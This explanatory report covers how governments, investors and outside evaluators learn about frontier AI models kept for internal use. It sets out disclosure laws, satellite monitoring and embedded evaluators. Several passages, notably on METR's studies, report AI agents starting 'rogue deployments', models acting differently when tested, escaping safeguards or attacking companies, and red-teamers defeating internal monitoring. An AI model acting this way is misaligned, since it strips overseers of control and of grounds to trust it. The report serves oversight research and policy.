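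The public can therefore be confident in the proof, and fairly confident that Anthropic has a model that can do mathematics at the highest level with an expert guiding it. A proof sets a minimum for what a model can do at one kind of task, but it doesn't show when the company trained the model, how often the model fails, or whether it is equally good at anything else. Exame adds that a correct proof is no evidence that the model is safe to use for other purposes.

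According to the timeline, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, and the news came out four days later. Alpöge says he asked Amodei whether he could announce the result and that there was "a constraint to respect". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Alpöge's note appeared the next day. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. He also wrote that he could not bear to wait any longer, which is plausible given that he had just helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Staff may find it easier to keep quiet about a better way of training AI models, since their employer pays them to keep such secrets.

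### Late system cards, and late facts

In the spring of 2025, two large companies released models without a system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no card, saying it was not a frontier model. Customers could still test both models themselves, which they can't do with a model kept inside the company.

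Practice has improved in some cases. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on the day it announced the model, even though most readers would never be able to use the model. Exame reports that OpenAI described pauses in its internal training and its decision to postpone GPT-6.1 Astra in a document dated 18 November 2026. These were among the most closely watched models, so they don't show that companies now publish every card on time.

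A company can also publish a report on schedule but omit an important problem it hasn't noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and logging. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company discovered the fault in April and described it in the August report. It searched the conversations and found no clearly malicious use.

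The August report also revealed that several contractors had obtained a key to models including Mythos Preview, which ran without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic had received a warning about this in April too. So people outside the approved group had been able to use a model unavailable to the public, and the public learned of it roughly four months later.

In an unusual check on its own honesty, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the August report. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid but left out the most informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published it, so readers could tell that something important was missing. Most companies tell readers less than this about their reports.

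### Why companies announce, and why they stay silent

The obvious reason to announce a model is to sell it. Anthropic gave the Mythos Preview partners up to $100 million in free credits and set a price for later use of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. News of a strong model can also impress investors, though securities law limits what companies can say. It probably helps with hiring too, since good researchers want to work with the best tools.

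Announcements can also help a company influence policy. When Calvin questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety, Amodei answered with a list that included the delay of Mythos and the company's extensive reports and cards. In his November essay, he described Anthropic's delay and called for laws requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. A lawmaker might take such a proposal more seriously from a company that had already slowed down. This gives Anthropic a reason to publicise its caution, though it doesn't make the announcements false.

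Companies may stay silent about a new model to protect their lead over competitors, which Amodei says is often only a few months among the leading American companies. A rival that learns a new ability is possible may know where to direct its research, even if it learns nothing about the method. Stix and colleagues expect competition to make companies less open as models become better at AI research. Thieves can also learn from an announcement that a company has something worth stealing, and Anthropic is moving its most sensitive work to restricted computing clusters to make theft harder. Announcements may also bring public backlash and government intervention, which Kokotajlo expects company leaders to fear. If governments gain the power to block internal deployment, as Amodei proposes, a developer that volunteers bad news will also risk having its deployment blocked.

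A company can get some of the benefits of an announcement without releasing the model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic got publicity, partners and a reputation for caution while keeping the model away from most attackers. This works best when the model has an ability that impresses outsiders, such as finding old software bugs or proving theorems.

A developer has more reason to stay silent about a model that is mainly good at AI research, since it may prefer to keep that ability to itself. Model 2 seems to be closer to this kind. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have withheld it because it was specialised for internal tasks, was too dangerous, or would speed up other companies if released. Anthropic could have used either of the last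 two reasons to justify saying nothing, but it disclosed the model in the same report in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". This is good evidence that a company will sometimes publish unflattering news, though it comes from the developer that has promised the most.

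## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

None of the main AI laws clearly requires a developer to tell the public about a frontier model that only its own staff use. Some require it to give a government office some information, usually in confidence. The public mostly becomes entitled to information when someone outside the company gets access to the model, so when developers must disclose depends largely on how each law defines access.

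### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its heavier duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer in the 2027 example, whose model used 3×10^26 FLOP, meets both conditions.

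A large developer must publish a framework on how it manages "catastrophic risk". Roughly, this is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help from the model with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover risks from internal use, but it describes the company's general approach, so it can be complete and accurate without mentioning that any particular model exists.

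The public learns about a particular model from a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it "deploys" the model. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing all this information in a system card.

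SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Employees are not third parties, so a developer can run a model internally for a year without having to publish a report on it. The law also makes an exception for third parties who get access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The exception is sensible, since a disclosure rule shouldn't discourage companies from inviting outside testers, but its scope is open to argument. If 40 partners use a model to find bugs in their own software, the report is due the day they start. But the developer can argue that the report can wait until general release if those partners mainly send back comments on how well the model works, since they are then evaluating it.

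Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview for defensive security work, which looks like use under SB 53. Assuming the model was above the law's threshold, SB 53 probably required Anthropic to publish some report on 7 April 2026, regardless of its own policy. The model's system card went well beyond the legal minimum.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the Office. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public-records law and told the Office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

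From 2027, state officials must also publish yearly anonymised, aggregated reports on safety incidents and employee warnings. SB 53 requires no such report on the internal-use summaries. The clause that lets officials pass documents to the Legislature and the Governor also mentions only incident reports and employee warnings, so legislators have no clear way to read the summaries.

An earlier draft would have made the summaries public. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, companies opposed this fiercely and legislators dropped it during negotiations. The law sets no minimum content for a summary, and a single AI Science Advisor at the Office reviews them all. The advisor could alert the Attorney General to an alarming summary, but Transformer reports that not even the governor could compel the company to act. Thomas Woodside,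 co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that outsiders cannot know what companies write.

The Legislature kept this information secret because releasing it might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold a description of how an internal model could escape its safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold how many developers filed or whether any reported a serious risk.

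SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. A spokesperson can decline to tell a journalist whether the company has a dangerous internal model, but a false denial could break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

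### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same provisions as California's law on transparency reports and internal use. An important addition, as Kwon and Casper point out, is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. California has no such requirement, so it has to work out for itself which companies its law covers.

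The New York filing, though, identifies companies but not the models they run internally. Officials would learn from it that the 2027 developer makes frontier models, which they could probably infer without it. The Act also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If a model ran on computers in Texas and all the staff using it worked in San Francisco, the developer could argue that the Act didn't cover it.

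The department's power to issue regulations may prove more useful. For instance, the department could specify what the internal-use summaries must contain, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of the Californian version.

Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315, in 2026. From January 2028 it will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. According to Transformer, the auditors will not judge whether the plans are any good. But an auditor checking whether a company follows its rules on internal use would presumably have to look at how it uses its internal models. Neither of the other two state laws requires an outsider to do this.

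### Europe's early notice

The EU's AI Act can require notice while a model is still in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", its term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. Under *Article 52*, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the company learns that it will.

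The provider will usually know in advance that its model will pass the threshold. In answers on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before a large pretraining run begins. Suppose the 2027 developer's run takes 90 days at a steady pace, from 3 October 2026 to 1 January 2027. The final total is 30 times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model passes it on the third day. The notice is due by 17 October, however, because the developer knew when it started that the model would pass the threshold. The Commission would then learn of the model eleven weeks before training ends and 319 days before the public can buy it.

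At that stage, nobody can report what the model can do. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and the provider can add arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

The notice might also lead to the public finding out, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. In principle, a model could appear on this list before its developer announces it. But the Commission must respect trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer could plausibly claim that the existence of an unreleased model qualifies as either.

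It is unclear whether the list exists. On 5 May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gave providers an email address for their notices but showed no list. The Service Desk's answers, as of 28 April, explained the duty to notify but didn't mention a published list. The Commission may have published one since, but claims elsewhere that it has are unconfirmed.

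If the list appears, its entries may not match the names people know. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large pretraining run as a single model. A developer could therefore train a listed model much further and use the improved version internally without having to notify the Commission of a new model. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a "release" is legally a new model may require non-public technical details.

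The Commission can also add a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting by July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The experts would need some evidence that the model existed. The Commission does not seem to treat such designations as urgent. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document in which the Commission moved the criteria for them down its list of priorities for the year.

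More detailed information comes later, through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a Model Report with detailed test results and a description of the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper explain that this duty begins when the company places the model on the market. For models that stay inside the company, regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, which the Code calls a high-level description. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

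All providers must publish a summary of the material they used for training. The summary helps copyright holders but reveals little about what the model can do.

### Does internal use count in the EU?

Pistillo calls the Act's treatment of internal deployment an open question. The Act's wording can support arguments both for and against treating a model that never goes on sale as "on the market".

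The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the other parts needed to use it, such as an interface. A company can bring a system under the Act by putting it into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it for the company's own use. For a model, the Act mentions only placing it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU left this difference in place when it amended the Act in July 2026. Read literally, the Act lets a company use its own model internally without any duty under the rules for models.

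The opposing argument relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can hardly use a model's weights without an interface, tools and connections to the company's code, which together make a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would therefore cover most internal models in operational use.

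But the same recital excludes a model that a company develops and uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market "at least" when the use is essential for providing a product or service in the Union, or affects the rights of people there. Freshfields, a law firm, lists such internal use alongside the Commission's more familiar examples of placing on the market, such as offering a model through an app or a cloud service.

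A model that answers customers' questions for its developer clearly passes this test. A model that does AI research is harder to classify. If it writes the training code for the next product, the company could say that the current product works without it, while a regulator could reply that the company could no longer develop its products without it. The Act also excludes models and systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exclusion should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up the development of its commercial models. Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service, and a developer could try to describe months of internal use as testing.

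The European Commission's reading of the AI Act isn't binding. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. Until a case reaches the court, a developer with an internal model must decide for itself whether it has anything to report.

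The dispute also limits the early notice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe must give notice during training, but one that intends from the start to keep the model for its own researchers can argue that it owes no notice, so the rule works best for models the public would have heard about anyway.

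### What Brussels has asked so far

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models and order companies to fix problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A fine of that size is harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

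The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff and was adding 38 people to the AI Office in July, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Interviews could be the best way for officials to learn about an internal model, if they know whom to ask.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety and security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients. In October, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a news agency report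 on cash.ch, named OpenAI and Anthropic and connected the requests with attacks by AI models on other companies.

So the public knew within weeks that the EU was asking questions, and within about two months which companies had to answer some of them. The answers go to the AI Office. If they are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, and a company that supplies false information can be fined. Outsiders still gain only a little, since they learn only that a regulator has started to look.

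### China's register

China has a public list, which the EU has only promised. Companies in China must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the first national list in April 2024. Each entry names the service and the company behind it.

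The register covers services, though, and the rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The register therefore can't reveal a model that a Chinese developer keeps for its own engineers, and is no better than the American laws on this point. It can confirm that a chatbot is legal, and may occasionally reveal a new product shortly before launch.

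### Federal policy in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The order covered even models that would never be released. The reports were to describe the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, and would have gone to the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

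Senators have since proposed a stronger replacement, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. As Kwon and Casper explain, the proposal would bar uncooperative developers from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore put little pressure on a company that never planned to release its model. The department would also have to know about a model before it could request it.

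In September 2026 the White House settled for a much weaker measure, a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed it. An auditor might well learn about unreleased models, but nothing in the reported outline would require the auditor or the company to tell anyone else, and no court can enforce the accord.

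### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic is now a listed company, so it must also disclose information under securities law, which protects investors. A company must disclose a model under that law only if the model matters to the value of its shares and a specific rule requires disclosure.

An American company files a prospectus when it first sells shares to the public. After that, it files quarterly and annual reports, and short notices within four business days of certain events, such as a change of auditor. Training a powerful model isn't one of those events, and companies have no general duty to publish everything that might move their share price. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can break the main rule against misleading investors, but silence alone does not.

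The difference gives companies a reason to choose their words carefully. If Anthropic told investors that its best model was the one on sale, while a far better one was doing much of the company's research, the statement could be misleading. Anthropic could avoid the problem by describing its progress vaguely, or by warning that future models may differ from current ones. Annual accounts show total research spending, so an investor might notice a jump but could not tell which model had caused it.

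Anthropic's share-sale filing has already corrected one false impression by distinguishing its chief executive's call for a slower pace from the company's own release plans. Without that distinction, an investor who had treated the call as a forecast might have had grounds to complain. The statement is useful to the public because misleading statements in such a filing could cost the company money, and because it shows how much weight to give an executive's essay.

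The law can also discourage a company from speaking, as Anthropic's quiet period may be doing. But staff who know about a valuable secret model can't trade on that knowledge, so a company that wants its employees to be free to sell shares has some incentive to announce the model. Whether a model is material, meaning important enough to investors, also depends on the size of the company. There is a stronger argument that a new internal model is material at Anthropic, which sells little besides AI, than at Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising.

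### The rules compared

The table leaves out Illinois, where audits start only in 2028, and the federal measures, none of which is both binding and in force.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer provides | Recipient | Deadline | Internal-only models | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, transparency report | Access for a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate | Uses, restrictions, summary of risk results | Public | By the day of access | Not covered | Ban on false statements; fines up to $1 million |
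| California, internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary with no minimum content | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Covered | One adviser; no independent verification |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus registration before operating in the state | As in California, plus the company's registration | Public for released models; state officials for the rest | Registration beforehand, then every two years | Summaries cover them; registration doesn't | No independent verification, but the state can add rules |
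| EU, notice | Model reaches, or will reach, 10^25 FLOP | Evidence about the threshold | European Commission | Two weeks | Disputed | Document requests, evaluations, large fines |
| EU, Model Report under the Code | Placing on the market | Detailed tests and capabilities | AI Office | When the model goes on the market | Disputed | As above |
| China, register | Offering a service to the public | Name of service and company; more for the regulator | Public and regulator | Before launch | Not covered | Security assessment |
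| US securities law | Share sales, regular reports, certain events | Facts that matter to investors | Public | Quarterly, yearly, or four business days | Only if material and a rule requires it | Regulator and shareholder lawsuits |

One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper identify in such rules is that their scope is often unclear. SB 53, for example, requires a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, but doesn't define "extensively." A company could take it to mean a thousand users, a model running for days without supervision, or anything else it finds reasonable.

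Another gap is that assessments happen at fixed times while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily through February while connecting it to new tools. Each change is too small to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria, but by March the assessment no longer describes the current system. Companies change products on sale less freely, because customers complain when an update breaks something.

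The last gap is that regulators depend on companies for information. An official can't demand documents about a model without knowing that it exists and that the law covers it, and for an internal model, usually only the developer knows this. Among current laws, the EU's notice requirement addresses this problem best, because the company must notify regulators without being asked. It therefore matters a great deal whether the requirement covers models that will never go on sale.

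Laws that require accident reports and protect employees who speak up may help with all three gaps, but they work only if something goes wrong or an employee takes a risk.

### The 2027 model, date by date

Suppose the developer in the example is a private Californian company with staff in New York. It has signed the EU's Code and plans to sell its model in Europe. It last sent California a summary on 31 January 2027, before internal use began. The table assumes that it obeys every rule and volunteers no further information.

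| Date | What governments know | What the partners know | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2026 | The Commission has notice of a very large model | Nothing | Nothing, unless the Commission lists the model |
| 1 January 2027 | New York has the company's registration; training has ended | Nothing | The company's general safety framework |
| 1 February | No new filing is due as staff start using the model | Nothing | Nothing new |
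| 30 April | California and New York have summaries of any risks the company assessed | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 1 June | The AI Office has a Model Report, if any partner uses the model in the EU | What the model does in their own work | That the model exists, and a summary of its risks, if the partners count as users |
| 1 September | All the reports due at release | The same as customers, plus three months' experience | The transparency report, and whatever customers discover |

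On the most favourable reading, the public learns of the model on 1 June, when the partners get access. If the company can show that its partners were mainly evaluating the model, American law lets it wait until 1 September. It can also delay the European report if all 40 partners are outside the Union. A company that wanted to delay disclosure as long as legally possible would choose American partners and ask them for a lot of feedback.

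The April summaries are the only American filings that could reveal the model to a government before June. They might describe it in detail or contain two paragraphs about "internal systems" without naming any. They might also be based on an assessment from January, before the staff had connected the model to the company's code.

If the company decides on 1 June to cancel both the limited and the general release, it never has to publish the public report. California and New York continue to receive their summaries. The Commission still has the notice from October, because the company was planning a European launch at the time, and its officials might ask why the model was never released there. If internal use turned out to count as placing the model on the market, they could also demand the full documentation. If the company had decided before training to use the model only internally, it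 would probably have argued that it didn't have to notify the Commission, and the Commission would not know to ask about the model.

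## What can independent monitors detect?

Some outsiders look for evidence of a model themselves instead of waiting for its developer to announce or report it. Researchers can study satellite images of data centres without the developer's permission, though they can't see a model in those images. Evaluators who work with a developer can examine the model itself, but the developer strongly influences what they see and publish.

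### Data centres seen from space

A frontier model needs a huge number of specialised chips, and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Outsiders can therefore see a company building capacity for a very large training run well before the run begins.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a database of these sites. Its *Methodology* explains that staff find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then use the images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the fans and chillers that remove it usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. TechSpot reports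 that Epoch's map puts Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at roughly 691 megawatts, and that the researchers relied on land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment.

Monitors next estimate a site's chips from its power. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, most estimates combine the site's peak power with the efficiency of the best-selling chips, adjusted for the company. Estimates are more reliable for the few operators that have disclosed their chips, as at the Colossus sites in Memphis.

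For a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and computing capacity equal to 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. (Google mostly uses its own chips, so the H100 is just a common unit.) An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training. Real training runs are slower than this, partly because chips have to wait for data, so suppose Google achieved 40 per cent of the maximum and used the whole site for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

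199,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about twice the training compute of the 2027 model. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the illustrative values in this table show.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site used | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of maximum speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Length of the run | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
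| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The high result is 40 times the low one, and that range doesn't include any error in the chip estimate. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity rose more than fourfold, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who knew the power exactly but guessed the wrong generation of chips could misestimate computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

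Google might not train models at the Omaha site, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of it. Epoch notes that companies may use such sites to experiment on models, train them or deploy them. From above, a building looks the same whether its computers are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of copies of an internal model. A company can also split one training run between several sites.

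In the 2027 case, an outsider with good images might have worked out in 2026 that the developer would soon be able to train a model of that size. The images would not show when training ended (1 January), when staff began using the model (1 February), or how good it was at research or hacking. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability, depending on their developers' data and methods.

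Outsiders may also find these estimates hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The firm SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies, so paying customers may be better informed than the public.

### Testing before release

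An outsider who wants to test a model before it goes on sale needs the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. Developers cooperated on 12, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

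Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar testing and have also relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private testers including METR, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

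The public learns more about a model at launch because of this testing, but seldom learns that the model exists any sooner. METR published its report on GPT-5 the day OpenAI launched the model. The British and American institutes published their joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it. Developers can also choose which results to repeat in their own documents. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

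The version that testers receive matters too. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. But *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes a judgement that METR's parent organisation at the time would need to test and fine-tune the final version of GPT-4 to judge the model's risks reliably.

Later testers often had the opposite problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how well a company monitors and controls its models, which outsiders can't judge by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests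 of a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

### METR's study of internal models

In early 2026 METR tried to address this problem by studying the AI that companies were using internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

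METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. This gave the public a rare assessment of unreleased systems by people who did not work for the developers.

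But METR's report came fairly late. The study covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the report to 19 May, 64 days after that period ended. Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview during the study, so METR may have known about the model a month before the leak. By the time METR published, the public had known about the model for almost eight weeks.

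The companies could not veto METR's public report, but they could redact or anonymise their own private information. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also leave the study without public notice. A company with an especially alarming model could therefore have withdrawn, and the public would not have known why it was missing. METR disclosed these terms. It also said that it had left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These limits make the report a poor guide to which company had the strongest hidden model.

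METR has been more critical when reviewing what a company has already written. For METR's first such review, in October 2025, Anthropic provided unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised in public. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Readers still could not check the evidence, but they learned that informed outsiders found it less convincing than the company did.

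METR also tests whether a company would notice its own models misbehaving. It lists two such exercises, each three weeks long. In one, its staff attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. In the other, they worked with an employee of the research group Redwood to attack OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses at both companies, so a developer's statement that it has seen no misconduct by its models may not be very reassuring.

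### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company all year can learn about a model during training and see how staff use it.

The first partner Anthropic named was not obviously independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it, and said it would pay Accenture for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

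In another dispute, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

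Anthropic has described three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier, reviewing the part of the August Risk Report about chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so the company wanted evaluators to see this information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the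 redactions were meant to keep other developers from benefiting. This is a real concern, but the redactions leave the public least able to check the kind of AI use that matters most for an internal lead.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it set out principles for assessments that included time to fix problems before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is normal when a finding could help an attacker, though it also delays the news. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four assessors:

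- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
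- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Their terms differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, but not "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff and can decline requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people outside the company's management will see them.

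Apollo's main restriction is on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

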